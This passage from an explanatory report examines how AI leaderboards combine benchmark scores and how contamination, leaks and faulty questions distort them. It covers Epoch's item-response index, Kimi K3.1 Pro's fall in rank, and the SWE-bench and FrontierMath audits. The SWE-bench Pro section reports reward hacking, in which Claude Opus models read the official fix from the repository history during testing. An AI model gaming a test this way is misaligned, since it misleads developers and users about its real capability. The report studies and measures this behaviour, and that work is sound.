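Designers therefore often rescale scores before averaging them, but stretching a test's scale has the same effect on the ranking as raising its weight. WildBench, the conversation test in HELM Capabilities, rates answers from 1 to 10, and CRFM converts a 1 to 0 and a 10 to 1, so each rating point equals about 11 percentage points. If CRFM had treated 5 as the lowest realistic rating and converted it to 0, each rating point would have equaled 20 percentage points, and WildBench would have had almost twice as much influence on the ranking.

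A designer could try to avoid such judgments by rescaling each test so that the lowest score any model gets becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, but this brings back the problem of irrelevant models. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two tests, B scores 80 and 75, and C scores 50 on both. After rescaling, A has 1 and 0.4, and B has 0.75 and 1, so B leads with an average of 0.875 to A's 0.70. Then a weak model D joins with scores of 60 and 0. The second test's scale now runs from 0 to 75, which raises A's rescaled score on that test to 0.8, and A leads with an average of 0.90 to B's 0.875.

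Artificial Analysis avoids this by using a fixed formula to convert AA-Briefcase ratings for the Intelligence Index. New models could still shift the ratings, so when it adds a model, it freezes the rating that the index uses for that model.

### Varied tests and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem shows that a problem must exist but not how large it is. Zhang and Hardt measured how far changes that should not matter could move the rankings on 11 leaderboards based on win rates and 7 based on average scores.

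For the win-rate leaderboards, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the set of lower-ranked models whose addition would reorder that top group the most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one model moved at least half the distance from the top of the group to the bottom. That can be as little as two places, because seven of the 11 leaderboards covered only 26 image-generating models, and the top 20% of such a list is about five models.

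For leaderboards that average scores, they simulated replacing some of the correct answers in each test with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their order. They again searched for the most disruptive combination, replacing up to about 99% of the answers in a test. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six varied tests, the combination they found reversed the order of 54% of all pairs among 100 models, or 13% when at least half of each test had to stay intact. On GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tests, only 11% of pairs were reversed even with the 99% limit.

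The study also measured how much the tests within each leaderboard disagreed, on a scale from 0 (identical rankings of the models) to 1 (rankings no more alike than random ones). The Open LLM Leaderboard scored 0.82 and GLUE 0.16. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 among leaderboards that average scores and 0.61 among those that use win rates, for which the researchers had to estimate some missing scores.

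The results for averages are less surprising than the phrase "irrelevant changes" suggests. Shrinking every gap on a test by the same proportion has the same effect as cutting the test's weight, and a cut of up to 99% is a major change. Varied tests make reversals more likely because, in more pairs of models, each model beats the other on some test. Zhang and Hardt also searched for the worst case, so ordinary changes would usually have smaller effects. Their trade-off is still a useful warning against judging a leaderboard by its stability alone, since one that repeated a single test 100 times would be perfectly stable but measure only one thing.

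### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A mean score is also fair only if all the models took the same tests. A model that took only easy tests could have a higher average than a better model that took hard ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Astra came first in September, deals with this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty along with each model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach and used it to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress.

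The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

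| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models near its difficulty level, but models far above that level all score close to 100%, and those far below it all score close to 0%. WeirdML separates models less sharply but over a wider range.

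The index can place models that took different tests on one scale because other models took more than one of those tests. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. Model P scores 50% on test 1, so its capability equals the difficulty of test 1. Model Q scores 73% on the same test, so the formula puts it 10 points above P. Q then scores 50% on test 2, so test 2 must be 10 points harder than test 1. If model R takes only test 2 and scores 50%, the index rates it the same as Q and 10 points above P, although P and R have no test in common.

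Real results never fit together so neatly, and nobody knows the slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, looking for the combinations of values that make the recorded scores most plausible. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Each model's published score is the average of its plausible values, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI has put the benchmarks on a common scale, because scores near either end are weak evidence of how capable it is.

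Old tests are useful here even when they are trivial for current models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists HellaSwag and PIQA, two early tests of common sense, alongside Humanity's Last Exam. Older models that took both easy and moderately hard tests link the early results to the recent ones.

### Why a specialist can rank low

Item response theory can rank models in the same order as an average. Stanford CRFM tested a simpler version, the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope. When all models answered the same questions from one dataset, their estimated abilities put them in exactly the same order as their average scores. The two rankings can differ when models have taken different tests or when questions have different slopes.

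The slopes act as weights that nobody chose. If a model has results on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and the two are equally noisy, an extra point on ARC-AGI raises its estimated capability roughly 2.6 times as much as an extra point on WeirdML, which is the ratio of their slopes. A benchmark gets a steep slope when its scores rise quickly with the capability that the other benchmarks also measure. If a benchmark's results have little to do with the rest, the fit gives it a shallow slope or treats much of its variation as noise.

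Describing each model with a single number puts specialists at a disadvantage. For example, suppose eight benchmarks each have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. A specialist scores 90% on the first and 40% on the other seven, while a generalist scores 55% on all eight. The specialist's estimated capability is about 144 and the generalist's is about 147, because the fit treats the specialist's 90% as mostly luck. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Its separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly make up for this.

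The index also depends somewhat on which other models are in the data. A new model's results can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. According to Epoch AI, values may shift slightly even for models with no new results. A slight shift can reorder two models with nearly equal scores, so the index reduces the effect of irrelevant models on the ranking but does not eliminate it.

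A more serious weakness is that the method ignores tests for which a model has no reported score. If a developer reports only its model's good results, the formula corrects for the difficulty of the reported tests but not for the developer's selection. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

### The Progress Index

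On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a similar measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. It is meant to keep a consistent scale so that readers can compare models released years apart.

The Intelligence Index cannot do this because its scale changes with its tests, which is why Astra's score fell after the September changes. Item response theory can account for harder tests by estimating their difficulty, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new tests.

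The two indexes also measure different things. Artificial Analysis weights the tests in its Intelligence Index to reflect real-world use, so a test can count for a lot because customers care about the skill. An item response model gives more weight to tests that indicate general capability well, whether or not the skill is useful. Fixed weights can also lower the rank of a model that is strongest in one skill. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA with 78%, but that test has a weight of only 5%, and Argon came sixth overall with 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

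Epoch AI combines its own results with those of outside leaderboards and developers, which gives its index a wider range of tests than the Progress Index. The Progress Index uses Artificial Analysis's own evaluations, so developers cannot choose which results to submit, but the ranking depends on one company's choice of tests. Its chart shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, which favors models that gain a lot from extra computation. The chart does not show the added cost. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

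### Three winners from the same scores

A small example shows how much the choice of method can matter. Three models take three tests, and an item response model has already estimated each test's slope from many other models' results.

| | Test 1 (slope 0.08) | Test 2 (slope 0.08) | Test 3 (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 61 | 62 | 50 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| Model C | 55 | 55 | 60 |

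If the tests are equally difficult and equally noisy, weighting each score by its test's slope gives roughly the same model ranking as the full item response calculation.

| Method | A | B | C | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.33 | Every place gained is worth the same, however small the gap |
| Mean score | 57.7 | **61.7** | 56.7 | A point is worth the same on every test |
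| Average weighted by slope | 55.0 | 55.8 | **57.8** | All tests measure one capability, and steeper tests measure it better |

Mean win rate ranks A first because A is never last and beats B on test 1, by a single point. The mean score ranks B first because of its 18-point lead on test 2. The item response model ranks C first because the only test C wins has the steepest slope. If all three slopes were equal, this method would rank the models in the same order as the mean score, with B first.

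## Kimi K3.1 Pro: more private questions and a fall from fourth to ninth

On October 23, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. That would make it an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Kimi entered version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with 55 points, 3 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53, and that no open-weight model had ever scored so close to the leaders. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 215 models on its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page.

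Four days later, Artificial Analysis launched version 5. Kimi now scored 46, 12 points behind Opus, which scored 58 in both versions. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reported that Kimi had dropped to ninth. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had joined the list above Kimi the day before the article appeared, so one of the five lost places may be due to Carbon rather than the new tests.

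Artificial Analysis stressed that 60% of the new index is based on private test sets or held-out answers. Pearl linked this to benchmaxxing, training a model to score well on known benchmarks. The most direct way is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data. A model that has memorized published questions should do worse on secret ones, which could explain some of Kimi's fall, but more than half of the 12-point gap comes from two tests that are not private.

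### What version 5 changed

The table gives the weights in percent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists which tests in version 5 are private.

| Test | v4.3 | v5 | Private in v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| GDPval-AA (work tasks) | 10 | – | |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 10 | 5 | No |
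| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 5 | – | |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code changes) | – | 15 | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10 | 10 | No |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 10 | – | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific computing) | – | 15 | No |
| CritPt (physics) | 10 | 10 (v2, hard subset) | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10 | 10 (HLE-Diamond) | No |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | 15 | 15 (v1.1) | Yes |

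The company moved 30% of the weight to two new tests, with 15% going to FrontierCode, which is private, and 15% to Terminal-Bench-Science, which is not. FrontierCode accounts for the entire rise in the private share from 45% to 60%, because the other private tests kept their weights.

The index kept three tests in new editions. HLE-Diamond is a refined version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions written by subject experts. The new version is split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. The new CritPt leaves out 30 of 70 physics problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts, and it lets models run code. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed published and saturated questions and corrected faulty ones, which lowered scores by 2 points on average.

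### Where the 12 points come from

The table splits Opus's lead over Kimi by test, as with Astra's lead over Sol. The scores for AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf come from *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). That comparison predates version 5, but those two tests did not change.

| Test | Private | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index points added to Opus's lead |
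|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | No | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | No | 68% | 37% | 3.10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Yes | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.70 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Yes | 61% | 45% | 1.60 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Yes | 70% | 73% | −0.15 |
| GDP.pdf | No | 26% | 31% | −0.25 |
| AA-Briefcase, AA-Omniscience and Terminal-Bench 4.0 together | Mixed | | | At most 1.25 |
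| Total | | 58 | 46 | 12 |

Kimi can have scored at most 28% on FrontierCode. When Artificial Analysis announced version 5, it counted Kimi as an open-weight model and named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the best of that group, with 28%.

Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond account for 6.85 points, or 57% of the gap. Kimi made up a little of this on the other two public tests, GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0, where its 67% was the highest of any model.

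Splitting the index into public and private tests gives a clearer result. Assuming Opus scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, an index of the four public tests, with their present relative weights, would give Opus 58 and Kimi 43. An index of the five private tests would give Opus 58 and Kimi 48. Kimi would trail by about 15 points on the public tests and 10 on the private ones, whereas contamination alone would make the gap smaller on the public tests.

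The public tests also account for most of the growth in the gap since version 4.3. Adding Terminal-Bench-Science widened it by 3.75 points. Opus had led Kimi by 61% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, which contributed 0.9 points to the gap, while its replacement, HLE-Diamond, contributes 3.1. Those two changes account for about 6 of the 9 extra points. FrontierCode added at least 2.7, and the new edition of CritPt added 0.9.

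Even the CritPt increase may have little to do with secrecy. If both models solved the 30 problems that Artificial Analysis left out, Opus's 16-point lead on the remaining 40 would be only about 9 points across all 70. The sample is also small. By Miller's formula, the standard error of the gap is up to 11 points for CritPt, compared with 8 for Terminal-Bench-Science and 2 for HLE-Diamond, so chance could explain the CritPt result but not the other two.

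### Evidence for contamination

A new public test can work like a private one because developers have had little time to train on it. Kimi's low score on Terminal-Bench-Science is therefore weaker evidence against contamination than its low score on HLE-Diamond, whose parent test dates from January 2025. But Moonshot knew about the science test before it released Kimi. Its launch materials, which Franzen reproduces, listed scores on that test of 38.1% for Kimi, 63.3% for Opus and 68.1% for Astra. Anyone who read that table on October 23 could have predicted that an index with more science would lower Kimi's rank.

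The results in coding fit contamination better. The table shows how far Opus led Kimi on four of the tests.

| | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0: no lead | FrontierCode 2.0: at least 18 points |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science: 25 points | CritPt v2: 16 points |

If Kimi had trained on published questions, Opus's lead should be larger on the private test in each row. In coding, it is much larger. Kimi's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 also rose from 13% for the earlier Kimi K3 to 67%, while its SciCode score rose by only 2 points.

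But Terminal-Bench checks only whether the work passes a set of tests, while FrontierCode also checks whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Training on similar tasks could also have raised the Terminal-Bench score without any leak. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and a program rewards success. That practice can improve a real skill, or it can help with little beyond tasks in the test's own style.

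Another hint is that when HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam, Opus's score rose by 7 points and Kimi's fell by 15. If the new edition keeps 1,000 of the original 2,500 questions unchanged, and Artificial Analysis had used all of them before, Kimi must have scored about 62% on the 1,500 dropped questions and Opus about 56%. That lead would be suspicious if many of the dropped questions had wrong reference answers, since a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer unless it has seen the answer key. The editors may instead have rewritten questions, or HLE-Diamond's even split between reasoning and knowledge may suit Kimi less. Scores on the dropped questions would show which of these happened.

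Kimi's results on private tests of office work count against contamination as the main explanation, because memorized questions cannot have produced them. Artificial Analysis has never published the AA-Briefcase tasks, and its *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 already had the second-highest rating on them in July. Kimi K3.1 Pro raised that rating from 1,543 to 1,678, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, Grok 4.7 and even Gemini 4 Carbon. It also beat Opus on AutomationBench-AA, another private test.

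### Stephen Hsu's explanation

The physicist Stephen Hsu suggested a different cause in a post that Pearl quotes. He thought US models were ahead in mathematics and science, and said the Chinese laboratories he had talked to "have not prioritized this area at all."

Three of the four tests on which Kimi is known to trail Opus by a wide margin consist largely or entirely of science or expert academic questions. The exception, FrontierCode, tests ordinary software engineering, one of Kimi's supposed strengths. Moonshot's announcement emphasizes coding, 3D design and financial research. Other open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were also weak at science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the others scored under 10%, while Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 20%.

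"At all" is probably too strong. Kimi K3 scored 7.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on the first leaderboard of Terminal-Bench-Science, which researchers at Stanford University lead. Their successors scored 34% and 59% in Artificial Analysis's test. The harnesses may differ, but both developers' models seem to have gained well over 20 points, and the gap between them hardly changed. Moonshot may have deliberately improved its model's scientific work, or general training in using tools may have carried over. Hsu's account rests on private conversations, and outsiders cannot see how any of these companies divides its training effort.

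Kimi may also be somewhat less capable overall, in a way that easier tests did not reveal. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi matched the level of a closed US model on the Progress Index within 93 days. A general lag of about three months would lower its scores on hard tests in every field. But it would not explain why Kimi beats Opus on some of those tests, so the kind of task must matter too.

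### A test that could separate the explanations

The best comparison would use public and private questions of equal difficulty. A test designer could write one large set, split it at random, publish half and keep the rest secret. Models trained before publication should do equally well on both halves. If a later model scored 60% on the published half and 50% on the secret half, the likely reason would be exposure to the published questions. If it scored 37% on both, it would be weak in the subject. Running the experiment once with coding tasks and once with science tasks would test both explanations for Kimi's fall.

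Such a test needs about 770 questions in each half to distinguish a 5-point drop from chance when models score near 50%. With 66 tasks in each half, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the drop would have to be about 17 points.

Artificial Analysis has built something close to this for factual recall. It published a subset of AA-Omniscience v1.1, chosen so that accuracy and the rate of false answers match those on the private questions. A future model that does much better on the published subset than on the private questions would be suspect. This comparison could not be used to check Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores, however, because a developer could train on one test's questions and not another's.

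Moonshot AI has since put the model's files on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Researchers with enough computing power can now test the model on their own questions without sending those questions to Moonshot.

### Six winners on nine tests

Kimi ranked ninth overall but first on one of the nine tests. Five other models held the remaining first places at the launch of version 5.

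| Model | Tests it led on October 27 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | FrontierCode 2.0, HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt v2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AA-Briefcase |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | AutomationBench-AA |
| Muse Wonder Full | GDP.pdf |

Kimi ranked ninth, but a customer who wants a model for command-line work still has good reason to try it, particularly since it cost half as much per token as Opus.

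Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead the next day with 59 points, one more than Opus, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It had the top score on HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and AutomationBench-AA, where it displaced Opus, Astra and Argon. Six models still shared the nine first places, and Carbon did not lead in coding or office work.

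Pearl found that Google mentioned the ranking in the second sentence of its launch post, although only selected users could try the model. Much of Carbon's lead depended on its low rate of false answers on AA-Omniscience, which was 11%, compared with 50% for Opus. That rate has a weight of 5% in the index, so the difference adds up to almost 2 points, more than Carbon's entire lead.

### What private tests cost

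Artificial Analysis reasonably wants to make the index harder to game, since companies advertise their rank within hours. But the private questions are only partly secret, because testing a closed model usually requires sending them to the developer's servers and trusting the developer not to keep them.

Private tests are also harder to check. Anyone can read the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, look for mistakes and rerun a model that scored surprisingly badly. Outsiders can't do this for FrontierCode 2.0, so a faulty task or a harness that suits one model could go unnoticed. Cognition launched that benchmark on the same day as version 5, and Artificial Analysis immediately gave it 15% of the index. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure coding.

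Outsiders must therefore trust the companies that hold the questions. Pearl points out that Artificial Analysis is a private firm, not a standards body or an academic institution. Its website offers products such as a model recommender and a data platform. If the developers it ranks are also customers, it has a financial reason to avoid upsetting them, and private questions make any favoritism harder to detect. Investors can also have their own interests, and DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by AI researcher Andrew Ng, disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* that Ng has a stake in Artificial Analysis. Nothing in Kimi's results suggests favoritism, since the scores Artificial Analysis published show that the public tests hurt Kimi most.

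Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its index has limitations and may not apply to every use, but says it is confident that no other metric offers a more useful overall comparison of language models. The company did not allege contamination in Kimi's case. It said in its announcement that the gap between open-weight models and the leaders is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, the two public tests that account for most of Kimi's deficit.

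## SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath: leaked and faulty questions

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results don't show whether leaked questions raised its score. Testers have got models to recite answers from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of software repairs, which is more direct evidence of a leak. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 98% in the hardest tier, keeps most of its problems private, but 42% of them contained errors until June 2026.

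A leaked question can lift a model above better ones, because it helps only the models that have memorized the answer or can look it up. A faulty question that every model fails lowers all their scores equally, so it doesn't change the ranking.

### What SWE-bench Verified asks of a model

Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. The model receives a problem report and the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the other checks that the change has not broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

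The original SWE-bench dates from 2023. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

The answers to SWE-bench Verified were public from the start. Each project's code history contains the tests and the developers' own fix, called the gold patch, and release notes often describe the change. Many AI companies train on such code. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool that searches web-scale text for exact matches, found that benchmark questions also reach training data through online quizzes that reuse them and through blogs and papers that quote them as examples.

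### OpenAI's decision to stop

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

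| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation and reject other correct fixes | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description. A model that writes a working fix under any other name therefore fails.

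OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 problems are 16.4% of the 500, well above the error rate of 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a model could solve those 82 problems only with inside knowledge, the highest score without it would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

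Some models did have information that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the leading score's 6-point rise over the previous six months. The faulty tests therefore increased the leak's effect on scores, because a model that had memorized the fix could supply the missing name, while a model that had never seen it failed even if its code worked.

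### How testers detect a leak

The most direct way to detect leaked questions is to ask a model for details it could know only from training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. These examples prove that the models saw some of the tasks in training, but they don't show which model gained most, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each could recite.

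*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models recall benchmark tasks. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece and checked whether the model mentioned details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

Testing whether a model can recite a question can miss contamination or falsely suggest it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) explains that word-for-word memory usually takes repeated exposure, so a model may have trained on a question without being able to recite it. A model can also guess a detail from general knowledge of a project, so its accuracy suggests memorization only where it exceeds its accuracy on material outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026)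 cites a study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside it.

Testers can also compare scores on questions from before and after a model's training cut-off. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified, but only 17.3% of 110 tasks that appeared after its release. The newer tasks may be harder, so the 29.5-point gap does not measure the leak.

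A similar check compares a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer has not seen. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, while Epoch AI holds out the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the accessible part of Tiers 1–3 and 42% on the held-out part. On Tier 4, the hardest set, it scored 25% on the accessible part and 55% on the held-out part, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant.

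### Look-alike questions

Writing new questions that resemble the old ones avoids much of the problem of unequal difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of school arithmetic problems that researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K, a widely used public test. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets.

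In the same study that measured recall, Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to code by disguising existing tasks. They renamed files and functions, reordered the code, and reworded the descriptions, but kept the bugs and tests the same.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
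| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |

GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks and trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. The standard error of the gap between the two models is about 3 points by Miller's formula, so this reversal could be chance. The drops in score from the original tasks to the disguised ones are statistically significant. Gemini's drop is not directly comparable with the others, because the researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak.

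Renaming caused most of the drop. On its own, it lowered the scores of three of the models by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered scores by at most 2. The models seem to have relied more on familiarity with the projects than on memory of the task text. In one Django task, a model took 37 actions to find and fix the bug in the original code and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version.

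Unfamiliar names might make any code harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini still solved 17.3% of them, or 19 tasks. This supports their explanation, but the check is weak. If the disguise had cut the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only about four or five fewer tasks, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

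### A different order on the replacements

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. No model that OpenAI probed could recite a complete fix from it. But ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that many models could find the answers during the test, citing an analysis by Datacurve, a company that sells coding data. The test environment included the project's full history, with the official fix in it. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix in more than 12% of the runs that Datacurve reviewed, while most other models never did.

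Later models copied far more. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. Jain works at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The company reran the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted. According to gmagazine, Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7, but Opus 4.6 lost less than 1. These changes would have erased a lead of up to 13 points for Opus 4.8 over Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's small loss does not necessarily mean that it copied little, because copying raises a score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed.

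Even the order of two leading models on SWE-bench Pro depends on whose figures you use. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* puts Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4 by 56.7% to 50.5%, using the same harness for both. In the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 leads by 57.7% to 53.4%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work, as in SWE-bench Verified, but *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random problems, found overly lenient tests more often than any other fault. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because of copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

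Datacurve built its own replacement, DeepSWE, now part of Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index. Leading models often look close on public leaderboards, but VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that GPT-5.5 came first on DeepSWE with 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest rival. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* reports that Datacurve had to retract DeepSWE scores after exposing the answer to a model in the same way.

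Testers can stop a model from copying answers during the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all project history from after the original report. These steps cannot remove what the model learned in training. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic left out problems that Claude Opus 4.7 showed signs of having memorized. This makes the model's score less affected by memorization but harder to compare with a score from another company, which may have counted different problems.

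### FrontierMath's corrections

FrontierMath's problems have answers that a program can check, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers checked the benchmark, Epoch AI released a corrected version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the number of changes.

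| | Corrected | Removed | Left in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Scores rose sharply on the revised FrontierMath, with GPT-5.5 going from 35% to 73% on Tier 4, but Epoch AI said the rankings stayed similar. In the old Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If all those errors had made the expected answers wrong, even a perfect solver could have scored only 62%, and Astra's 98% would have been impossible.

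GPT-5.5's two scores mean it solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 and 30 of the 41 in the new one. Removing seven problems that it had failed would raise its score only to 41%. The 12 corrected problems probably explain most of the remaining rise, but not all of it, because 12 more correct answers would bring the total to 29. At least one more correct answer must have come from luck or from a change in how Epoch AI ran the test.

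Two models can switch places even when the overall rankings stay similar. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4, solving one more problem than GPT-5.5. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists it at 58.5% on the new version, six problems behind GPT-5.5. The corrected problems were in effect new questions, and GPT-5.5 seems to have done better on them. With only 41 problems, though, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so GPT-5.5's lead of nearly 15 points could also be due to chance.

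### When the same number of faults reverses an order

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Model A answers 60 of the 80 sound questions correctly, and model B answers 56. Both cases below have 20 faulty questions, but in the second, B gives the key's wrong answer on 8 of them.

| | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions correct | 60 | 56 | A |
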